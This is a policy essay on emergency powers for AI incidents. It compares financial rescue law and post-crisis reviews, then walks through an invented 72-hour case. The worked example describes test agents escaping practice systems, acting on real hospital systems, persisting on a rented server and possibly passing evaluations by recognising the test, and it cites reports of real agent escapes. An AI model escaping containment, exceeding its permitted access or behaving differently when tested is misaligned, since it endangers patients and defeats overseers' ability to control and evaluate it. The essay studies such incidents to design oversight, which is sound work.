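In 2010 Congress narrowed section 13(3) too. The Federal Reserve can now lend under it only through a programme with broad-based eligibility, so it can't design a loan for one company as it did for AIG. Under a later Federal Reserve rule, at least five firms must be eligible. The Treasury Secretary must approve each programme beforehand, and insolvent firms can't borrow. The Federal Reserve must still report to Congress within seven days, as the 2008 law required.

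Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson argue in *Firefighting* (2019) that such limits leave officials less able to fight the next crisis. Congress wrote the limits with the last crisis in mind, but the next one may start with a single firm in a part of the market that nobody is watching. Officials also lose time if they have to look for a way around a ban. The three men used the powers that Congress cut back, so they have an interest in defending them, but they also know from experience how those powers worked.

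The argument for limiting emergency powers is that they depend on public consent. If Congress had not limited the powers used in 2008, public anger about the rescues might have led it to abolish them. Requiring Treasury approval also makes an elected government responsible for a decision that could cost the public money.

Events since then mostly support the reply. Money-market funds suffered another run in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve set up a lending programme within days, with the Treasury's approval and $10 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to cover losses. Congress then suspended its ban on guarantees for the rest of the year. On the Sunday after SVB failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve opened another programme to all eligible banks, again with Treasury approval. Neither the need for approval nor the rule on eligibility seems to have caused a harmful delay.

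But both were broad shocks, which suited the new rules. No crisis at a single firm like AIG has tested them yet. The Treasury's veto has also caused conflict. In November 2020, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend several of the pandemic programmes, although the Federal Reserve said publicly that it wanted to keep them all.

Switzerland's parliament had even less say. In April 2023 its lower house voted against CHF 109 billion in guarantees for the Credit Suisse takeover, but a small parliamentary committee had already approved the guarantees on behalf of both houses. This arrangement protected the rescue from a sudden reversal, but holding a vote that could not change the decision is unlikely to win members' support for the next one.

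An AI committee would benefit from accepting limits on its powers before it issues its first controversial order. If it waits, an angry legislature will probably write the limits, and may ban whichever tool the committee has just used.

### Comparing the reviewers

Courts decide whether an order was lawful, but someone also has to find out whether it was wise and what went wrong. Four financial reviews made different trade-offs between speed and independence.

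| Review | First public findings | Who ran it | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve review of SVB | 7 weeks after the failure | The Federal Reserve's own head of supervision | Full access to its confidential files |
| Congressional Oversight Panel | About 10 weeks after Congress created the rescue programme | Five members chosen by congressional leaders | Hearings and requests, but no subpoenas |
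| Special inspector general for the rescue programme | About 4 months after Congress created it | A presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate | Subpoenas and criminal investigations |
| Swiss parliamentary inquiry into Credit Suisse | 21 months after the takeover | Members of both houses of parliament | Government files, including secret ones |

The Federal Reserve's review was the fastest, and it criticised the Federal Reserve more than one might expect from an internal report. The staff who conducted it had not supervised SVB, and they released documents that normally stay secret. But Michael Barr, who led the review, had been in charge of supervision for the bank's last eight months. Michelle Bowman, a fellow governor, later criticised the review's narrow scope and called for an independent investigation.

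The Congressional Oversight Panel showed how useful an outside reviewer can be while a programme is still running. In February 2009 it estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for bank shares and other assets worth about $176 billion. Congress could use that finding while there was still money to spend. However, the panel depended on the Treasury's cooperation to get documents.

The special inspector general, Neil Barofsky, could demand them. In November 2009 he reported that the New York Fed had made little effort to get AIG's trading partners to accept less than full payment. His independence was initially in doubt. Treasury officials asked the Justice Department whether the Treasury Secretary could supervise him, and dropped the question only after he objected.

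The Swiss inquiry was slow but had the widest view, because it could compare what each authority knew and when. The Supreme Court later used the inquiry's report as evidence when it rejected an investor claim, according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law. *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue*, from finews.asia, describes how the administrative court's ruling on the bonds also reconstructs the rescue weekend over 78 pages. A court or inquiry can therefore establish useful facts even if its conclusion is later overturned.

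An AI committee needs both a fast review and an independent one. AI models change quickly, so a review that takes 21 months could recommend fixes for systems nobody uses any more. Within seven weeks, the technical agency could publish a timeline of who knew what, which orders officials gave and what happened next. The timeline shouldn't assign blame, because the officials writing it may be describing their own mistakes. An outside body with subpoena power could then take up to a year to judge the decisions.

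### When help encourages risk

Reviewers also need to ask whether the response made the next emergency more likely. If a bank's creditors expect a rescue, they lend to it cheaply without checking what it does, and its managers can take more risk. Some critics of the 2008 response think saving Bear Stearns in March led Lehman's managers and creditors to expect a rescue in September. This is hard to prove, since nobody can observe how they would have behaved if Bear Stearns had been left to fail.

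Governments can limit moral hazard by making sure someone in the industry still bears a loss. In 2023 officials protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors but not its shareholders, and the bank's senior managers lost their jobs. The law also required the FDIC to charge other banks for the cost of protecting uninsured depositors, which the FDIC estimated at about $16 billion.

Governments can relieve AI developers of some costs, even though developers don't usually need a cash rescue. The White House's advice to federal agencies in November would reduce liability for companies that report incidents. Governments can also take on the cost of repairing software that developers' models help people attack. On 17 November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the Super Intelligence Force's chair to launch a national effort against AI-enabled cyber threats, and warned that installing patches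 "can take weeks or months" (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). A developer might take fewer precautions if it expects the government to handle these repairs.

Suppose a developer can spend 3 units on stronger test enclosures, which would cut the yearly chance of a serious escape from 10% to 5%. If an escape would cause a loss of 100, the spending prevents an average loss of 5 and is worthwhile for society. The developer will pay for it if

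reduction in probability × loss × share of the loss it bears > cost

Suppose a precaution costs a company 3 and prevents a loss of 5. If the company bears the whole loss, it pays for the precaution because it saves more than it spends. If liability relief leaves it with only 40% of the loss, the precaution saves it just 2, so it doesn't pay.

Help that reduces a loss is different from help that shifts it to someone else. If faster patching reduced the damage an escape causes from 100 to 50, stronger enclosures would prevent an average loss of only 2.5, so spending 3 on them would no longer be worthwhile, even for society. The public would still have paid for the patching, so it would be fair to charge developers part of the bill, much as the FDIC charged the banks.

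A model that is too useful to switch off is perhaps the closest counterpart to a bank that is too big to fail. A developer whose model runs in thousands of hospitals may expect officials to avoid shutting it down, whatever the developer does. Liability rules would not remove that expectation. Hospitals need tested substitutes to make the threat of a shutdown believable.

The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy, which Graham describes, would make developers strictly liable for hacking by their AI agents. This would give developers a reason to prevent escapes, but also a reason to hide them. A safe harbour for developers who report escapes promptly would reduce the incentive to hide them.

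### Limits to write into an AI law

Emergency orders should expire automatically, so that anyone who wants to keep a model offline has to justify it again with newer evidence. Without an expiry date, the developer has to argue for lifting the order. But expiry does little if renewal is routine. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the President renews them, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. If the first order pauses a model for 72 hours, a different official should have to sign any extension, and after perhaps 30 days only the legislature should be able to grant one.

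Written reasons would also help avoid another dispute like the one over Lehman. Frick, summarising a Swiss government report of June 2024, writes that emergency law shifts power from parliament to the government, which therefore has a greater duty to explain itself. A proposal in parliament would require the government, the Bundesrat, to explain, each time it uses emergency powers, why the law permits it.

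One page of written reasons would be enough on the first night of an AI order. It should list the facts officials had confirmed, those they were assuming, the law they relied on and the milder steps they had rejected. Officials could add a fuller version within a week and keep dangerous technical details out of the public copy.

A judge should then review the order while it still matters. The 2010 financial reforms give a federal court in Washington 24 hours to rule on the takeover of a failing financial company that resists, and if the court misses the deadline, the takeover goes ahead. Nobody has used this procedure yet. An AI order could take effect at once but lapse unless a judge held a hearing and confirmed it within 72 hours. The judge would decide only whether officials had reasonable grounds at the time, because a court can't settle the cause of an escape in three days.

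Secret evidence makes a hearing less fair. In March 2026 the Swiss Supreme Court refused to let three bondholders see discussions between FINMA and UBS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026). In an AI case, the secret evidence might include a method for breaking encryption. Britain sometimes appoints a security-cleared lawyer to argue for a party that can't see the evidence, and an AI law could do the same.

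### Paying for a wrongful shutdown

People harmed by an emergency measure often get no compensation, even for large losses. In February 2026 the Swiss Supreme Court dismissed a hospital group's claim for CHF 15.7 million over the 2020 ban on non-urgent medical procedures (Bundesgericht's *Verbot nicht dringender medizinischer Eingriffe zu Beginn der Corona-Pandemie*, 2026). Even when a claim succeeds, it may be unclear who will pay. After the Swiss court ruling on Credit Suisse bonds, the fund manager Mark Lieb thought that neither UBS nor Swiss taxpayers would cover the bondholders' losses, according to Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025).

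An AI law should define a wrongful order by what officials knew when they gave it. An order to pause would be wrongful if officials ignored evidence that the danger had passed or acted for an unrelated reason. If the alarm was credible, the order would not be wrongful even if the pause turned out to be unnecessary, since officials who had to pay for every false alarm might hesitate to act.

Compensation should be calculated as in the *Starr* trial, where the court compared what happened with what would have happened without the government. Suppose a three-day pause costs a developer $30 million, but the developer would have stopped the model for one day anyway, at a cost of $10 million. If the order was wrongful, the loss it caused is $20 million. A fund that all large developers pay into could cover such claims, with the government paying when officials acted in bad faith.

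### Guarding against political use

A government that can shut down an AI model can also threaten to do so. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. A company might change how its model answers political questions or drop a lawsuit to avoid such an order, and the public would never see a document that mentioned either concession.

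Governments can also attach conditions to emergency help. When AIG needed its loan, the Treasury Secretary told its chief executive that he would lose his job as part of the deal. There was a case for that, since the company had failed. But in an AI emergency, the law should allow only conditions that reduce the danger, and void any others.

The law could also require officials to tell legislators from both parties about every order within seven days, as the Federal Reserve must for its emergency loans. The independent reviewer should see the alarms that did not lead to an order as well. If officials shut down one company's model after an escape but left the model of a company friendlier to them running after a similar one, that difference would be better evidence of bias than anything in their written reasons. With only a few cases a year, though, the reviewer may need a long time to tell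 bias from ordinary inconsistency.

### The proposed cyber and AI review board

A bipartisan bill in the US Congress would create a permanent cyber and AI review board, DiMolfetta reported on 18 November 2026 after a series of technology outages (*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use, and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers.

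The United States tried something similar in 2021, when President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and industry. The board took about seven months to review a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service and concluded that the intrusion was preventable. But it had no subpoena power, and the Department of Homeland Security chose its cases. Biden's order had told the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, but the department gave it a different case. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone networks.

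A board created by statute would be harder to abolish than its predecessor, which is the bill's clearest advantage. To improve on its predecessor in other ways, the board would need fixed terms for members, the power to demand logs and choose its own cases, and rules that exclude anyone with a stake in the company under review. It should also be outside any department that can order a shutdown, because it will have to judge those orders as well as the companies.

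A board that covers both cybersecurity and AI makes sense for a case like the Hugging Face break-in, but it should also be able to open a case when there has been no successful attack. The false police tip involved no hacking, and the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December had harmed nobody.

The bill will lapse in early January with the others this Congress has not passed. Its prospects after that are fair. Democrats take the majority in January, and Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Seven of the 26 founders of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans, although the White House has consistently opposed regulating AI (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The White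 House may accept a board that investigates and recommends more readily than a regulator that can block a model.

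## A worked example: the first 72 hours of an AI incident

The following incident and all its figures are invented. An American developer is testing AI agents on practice copies of hospital computer systems, but some of the agents act on the real systems of seven hospitals, four in the United States, two in Ireland and one in England. Anthropic's test model submitted the visa applications in a similar way. It was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found and submitted the real one, as Hoefer describes.

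The committee in the example is American. It has the five voting members, the expert reserve and the narrow legal powers proposed earlier, which no American body has today.

It has to assess two dangers separately. Agents may still be active in the hospitals, which would cause a loss of 200 units. The developer's public model, which many hospitals use, may also have the fault that made the test agents misbehave. That would cause a loss of 500 units, because the model has so many customers.

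The committee uses the earlier decision rule, but once it has taken a milder step, it counts only what a stronger one adds:

probability needed = added cost ÷ (added share of loss averted × loss)

| Step | Added cost per day | Added share averted | Loss | Probability needed | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the developer's agent tests | 1 | 25% | 200 | 2% | Within hours |
| Warn hospitals and keep engineers on watch | 2 | 20% | 200 | 5% | The watch, but not the warning |
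| Disconnect affected hospital systems | 40 | 50% | 200 | 40% | The systems, but not missed treatment |
| Stop the public model from acting on other systems | 10 | 50% | 500 | 4% | Within a day |
| Shut the public model down completely | 40 | 40% | 500 | 20% | Within days, but not customers' losses |

### Hour 0: Friday, 6 p.m.

The developer's engineer calls the emergency number nine hours after staff first noticed something odd. She names the seven hospitals and says the company has stopped the test. She doesn't know when the activity began, whether the agents changed any records, or whether some are still running on computers the company doesn't control.

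Loss of control is on the list of convening triggers, so the duty officer brings in colleagues from the technical, cyber and health agencies without first judging how serious the case is. They also don't debate whether the case counts as loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines the term partly by whether human oversight "adequately" constrains the AI, and officials could spend hours arguing over what is adequate.

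The duty officers estimate a one-in-three chance that agents are still active. This is little more than a guess, but it is far above the 5% that justifies warning the hospitals, and close enough to 40% that the principals should meet that night.

They ask the developer for its short-term containment plan, which covers what to do with the system while engineers look for the cause. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends writing this plan before deployment.

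> At 7:10 p.m., the chair and the head of the technical agency order the developer to pause all agent tests for 12 hours and preserve its logs. Duty officers phone the hospitals and their British and Irish counterparts. They take both steps because the developer cannot rule out continuing activity and neither step is very disruptive.

### Hour 6: midnight

All five voting members join by secure line. The developer's engineers answer questions, then leave the call. Their logs have shown no agent activity since 4 p.m. One hospital has found altered entries in its appointment system, but no patient is known to have been injured. It is still unclear why the agents left the practice systems.

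The quiet logs are weaker evidence than they seem. If the agents had stopped, the logs would certainly be quiet. If some agents were running elsewhere, the logs would still be quiet about half the time. The chance that agents are active therefore falls only from 33% to 20%:

(1/3 × 0.5) ÷ (1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 1) = 20%

The members estimate a 10% chance that the public model has the same fault. It shares much of its training with the test model, but the company restricts it more tightly. One member wants to shut down the public model to be safe, but Japan AISI, a government institute for AI safety, warns that failing to understand an incident's scope could lead to an excessive system-wide suspension. The hospitals' representative adds that wards use the model to check prescriptions. A 10% chance justifies the limit but not a complete shutdown.

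> 12:50 a.m. The committee votes four to one to limit the public model to answering questions for the next 24 hours. It extends the pause on tests to Monday evening. The Commerce Secretary signs. The committee concludes that the chance of a shared fault justifies a limit but not a shutdown. The dissenting member would have shut the model down.

### Hour 24: Saturday, 6 p.m.

By Saturday evening the two estimates have moved in opposite directions. Records from two hospitals and a cloud provider reveal activity from a rented server, hours after the developer's logs went quiet. Such traces would appear 80% of the time if agents were active and 10% of the time if they weren't, so the chance that they are active rises from 20% to 67%:

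(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%

Meanwhile, the technical agency has tested the public model all day in similar settings and found no fault. A faulty model might still pass one time in five, for example because it recognised the test. The chance of a shared fault therefore falls from 10% to 2%, below the 4% needed to keep the limit. Two members think a faulty model would pass half the time, which puts the chance at 5%, so they vote to keep the limit. The staff record both assumptions so they can check them later.

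The committee could either watch the rented server, which might reveal other copies, or cut it off. Brennen lists this choice between surveillance and interdiction among nine topics that an incident policy should settle in advance. Because patients are at risk, the members choose to cut the server off once engineers have copied its contents.

An alternate votes in place of the cyber defence official, who is on a flight. The British and Irish duty officers listen in and take the evidence to their own governments, which make the decisions for the three hospitals in their countries. The committee also asks other developers to search their logs, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face break-in.

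> 7:20 p.m. The committee orders the provider to cut off the server and the four American hospitals to disconnect the affected systems for 24 hours. It votes three to two to lift the limit on the public model. Its reasons are that outside records point to active agents and that tests of the public model found no fault. The chair will tell the public at 8 p.m. because patients will notice the disconnection.

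### Hour 48: Sunday, 6 p.m.

Reserve experts with no ties to the developer have joined the members. The hospitals have postponed 140 operations. Nobody has seen any agent activity for 22 hours, but the committee counts this as evidence only on the systems that are still connected, because a disconnected system would be quiet whether or not agents were active. If agents were active, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no activity on the connected systems. The committee therefore lowers its estimate of the chance that they are active from 67% to 17%, but it is still unclear how the incident began.

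Gomez and colleagues assess irreversibility in four layers: containment, control, the technical state of the systems and the state of society. Engineers can restore a hospital's systems within hours, but they can't undo the harm to a patient whose treatment came too late. Monday's clinics would also raise the daily cost of disconnection from 40 to 60, so the probability needed to justify it would rise from 40% to 60%.

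> 6:40 p.m. The hospitals may reconnect overnight, one at a time, while engineers monitor each one, because a 17% chance does not justify a Monday without these systems. The watch and the pause on tests continue because nobody knows the cause yet.

### Hour 72: Monday, 6 p.m.

Specialists have now searched every affected system without finding an agent. Such a search would miss an agent about one time in ten, so the chance that one is present falls to 2%, too low to justify the special watch. The specialists also found activity from 11 days before the call and two alerts that the developer's staff had dismissed. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company likewise missed several warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in.

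The five members still have to decide whether the developer may restart its tests. They put the chance of another escape in the next month at 15%, partly because OpenAI had a second escape after making repairs. A 30-day pause of all agent tests would cause a loss of 30 units and prevent 80% of the 200-unit loss from another escape, so it would be justified only if the chance of an escape were at least 19%. Pausing only the tests with internet access would cause a loss of 8 units and prevent 60% of the loss from an escape, which lowers the threshold to 7%.

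The narrower pause also gives the developer time to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work, as NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends. A judge held a hearing that afternoon and confirmed that officials had reasonable grounds for Friday's order.

> At 6:30 p.m., the committee ends the general pause. Tests with internet access stay paused for 30 days, or until the technical agency has checked the repairs. The committee keeps this narrower pause because the cause of the incident is unknown, and because it removes most of the risk at about a quarter of the cost of the general pause. An official who did not sign Friday's order signs the new one.

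### Where the process would stall today

No real government could follow this timetable in December 2026. The table names the missing element most likely to stop it at each hour.

| Hour | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trigger: no published list of events obliges anyone to convene the Super Intelligence Force | Trigger: no AI law obliges the developer to call | Information: the code of practice allows days for a report |
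| 6 | Lead: none of the force's four leaders holds the Commerce Department's powers | Lead: several bodies are still planning the response together | Lead: the AI Act sets no overnight deadline and names nobody to sign |
| 24 | Power: federal cyber directives do not bind private hospitals | Information: the developer's logs are in the United States | Power: hospitals come under national governments, not the Commission |
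| 48 | Information: officials have no tested way to get victims' and cloud providers' records over a weekend | Information: access to the unreleased model depends on the developer's goodwill | Information: the research exemption may block a demand for test records |
| 72 | Power: no clear authority to keep a domestic test paused | Power: an order would be hard to enforce against an American laboratory | Power: the research exemption again, and no enforcement in the United States |

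Washington mostly relies on cooperation. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Stan reports that President Trump has called September's accord with AI leaders "morally binding". Cooperation would probably work on Friday night, because this developer made the call itself and wants help. It would be harder on Monday, when the company wants to restart its tests and the committee doesn't want it to.

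The evidence that changed the estimate on Saturday came from hospitals and a cloud provider. If the hospitals had kept quiet, the committee would have gone on relying on the developer's logs. On 12 November, the task force was still discussing how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

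Britain may close some of its gaps sooner. According to Narayan, the government was considering in October how to address loss of control through a cybersecurity bill that was then in the House of Lords and covers essential services such as health. A real government would improvise ways around some of the other gaps, as the Commerce Department did in June, but it would lose hours finding out which ones.

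### The same Friday without an escape

Suppose instead that the developer reports that an unreleased model, in a sealed test, was able to break into the patient-record software most hospitals use. No agent has accessed a hospital's systems.

Gomez and colleagues name three conditions that together justify escalating before harm occurs: little time to intervene, a high probability of severe and irreversible harm without action, and nobody who can see both the danger and its results. A discovery like this one may not meet the first condition. The committee should still meet that night, mainly to restrict access to the model, secure its weights and decide who else needs to know. It can then take a few days to check the claim.

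| Decision | Agents in hospitals | Dangerous new ability |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | One night | A few days to decide, weeks to repair |
| What to pause | All agent tests | Release, and access beyond a small team |
| Public model | Limit it, then lift the limit | Leave it alone unless it has the ability too |
| Hospitals | Warn at once, disconnect on Saturday | Send the repair when it is ready |
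| First outside call | The hospitals | The software's maker |
| Other governments | The same night, with the traces agents leave | Early, but without the method |
| The public | Saturday evening | After most hospitals have installed the repair |

The time available depends on when someone else gains the same ability, and that need not be another leading developer. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite research from June by a University of Toronto team showing that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that changes its strategy as it spreads.

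Suppose the repair takes eight weeks, and each week there is a 3% chance that a hostile group gains the ability. The chance that one does so before hospitals are safe is

1 − 0.97⁸ = 22%

Spending three days checking the developer's claim adds only about one percentage point to the total chance. Telling every hospital at once might shorten the repair to five weeks, because their staff could prepare. But more people would know what to look for, and if that raised the weekly chance to 10%, the total over those five weeks would be 41%. Telling every hospital is better only if the weekly chance stays below about 5%.

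This is why the software's maker should hear first. Only the maker can repair the product for everyone, and it can start with a small team. The national cyber agency should hear next, because it can watch for attacks. The model might help with the repair. In two British pilots, AI helped find and address 1,352 flaws in the code of 18 government departments, according to Narayan.

Secrecy is unfair to hospitals, which stay exposed to a danger they don't know about. The committee should therefore review the decision to keep the weakness secret every week, and warn hospitals immediately if anyone starts using it. The committee also needs to know whether rival developers' models have the same ability. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* would let a government agency gather information about an incident and give it a "security-strengthening authority" over all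 relevant developers. Today, in all three jurisdictions, whether the developer made the first call would depend largely on goodwill, because most reporting duties apply only once harm has occurred.

### A checklist for judging a real committee

Mengesha and colleagues suggest a quick test of a government's readiness. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers today, who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom should that agency consult, and which legal powers would it need? The checklist below extends this test. An outsider should accept a "yes" only if the committee can produce a document, a name or the dated result of a test. If the answer to any of questions 1 to 4 is "no", the committee could lose the first night of the incident.

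1. Does a written list of events oblige developers to call, even if nobody has been harmed yet?
2. Does someone who can wake ministers or agency heads answer the emergency number at 2 a.m. on a Sunday?
3. Has the government named one leader, and a deputy who can sign orders when the leader is away?
4. Can the committee pause a test inside a developer's laboratory under existing law?
5. Can officials get records from victims and cloud providers within a day, without going through the developer?
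6. Does a technical agency that is independent of the developer put its finding in writing before the committee votes?
7. Have developers tested partial limits on their models in the past year, so that officials have a choice other than a full shutdown?
8. Have hospitals and other essential services practised working without the AI models they use?
9. Does every order expire automatically, and can a judge end it sooner?
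10. Do other affected governments have a named contact who would call them the same night?
11. Is there a separate procedure for dangerous discoveries that protects the method and says whom to warn first?
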